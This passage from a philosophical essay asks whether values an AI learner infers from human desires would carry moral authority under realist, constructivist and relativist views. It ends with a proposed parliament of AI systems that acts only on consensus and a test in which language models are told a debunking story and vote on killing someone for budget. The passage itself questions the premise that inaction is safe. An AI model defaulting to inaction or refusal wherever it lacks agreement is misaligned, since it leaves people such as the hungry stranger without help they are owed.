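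The comparison is persuasive, though some cultural values do seem imposed, such as the lowered hopes of people who have adapted to deprivation. But innate desires can seem alien too, as when someone hates his own quick temper. It seems more useful to ask how a person came by a value, and whether she would keep it once she understood its history, than to ask whether it came from genes or culture. Street would warn that she has to use her other values to decide whether to keep it. That is a serious problem for a realist who thinks she might be missing an independent truth, but less of one for someone who only wants to know which values she endorses.

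### What different metaethical positions would accept

Suppose the learner finds that nearly everyone innately distrusts outsiders, and predicts that people in nine of ten cultures would still endorse this distrust after long reflection. Whether that would give the distrust any moral authority depends on what makes moral claims true.

Moral realists would accept this as psychology, but many would add that all nine cultures could be wrong. These realists would treat the agreement as evidence about morality only if they had reason to think that the drive or the reflection tends to lead people to moral truths. A realist like Railton, who thinks facts about value are a kind of natural fact, could use more of the method, because evidence about what people need and how they would respond to better information would be evidence about what is good for them. He would still have to ask how the distrust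 affects the outsiders.

Constructivists think moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would produce from people's own attitudes. Street defends a view of this kind. For constructivists, the inferred values are the starting material, and the result of reflecting on them could have authority. But the choice of procedure matters. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists several candidates, including full information, the removal of biases, and negotiation between people with different perspectives, and these could give different answers about outsiders.

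Constructivism doesn't protect every value from debunking either. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up the belief after learning how it evolved, it was false by the constructivist's own standard.

Relativists think moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a particular society, much as claims about good manners are. They could accept the learner's account of each culture as a guide to what is right there. They would find averages across cultures, or the judgments of societies that never existed, less useful, because neither has special authority over the host's village. Relativism also does little to help a machine that has to act in the nine cultures and the tenth at once.

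A designer probably won't know which position is correct. Following whichever seems most likely ignores how much is at stake if it is wrong. Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral and metaethical views, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. As a first test, they would tell three language models that a surprising discovery had debunked the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The plan assumes that doing nothing is usually safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it isn't safe in combat or on a motorway. It also wouldn't be safe for the stranger at the host's door, who would go hungry if the systems couldn't agree.
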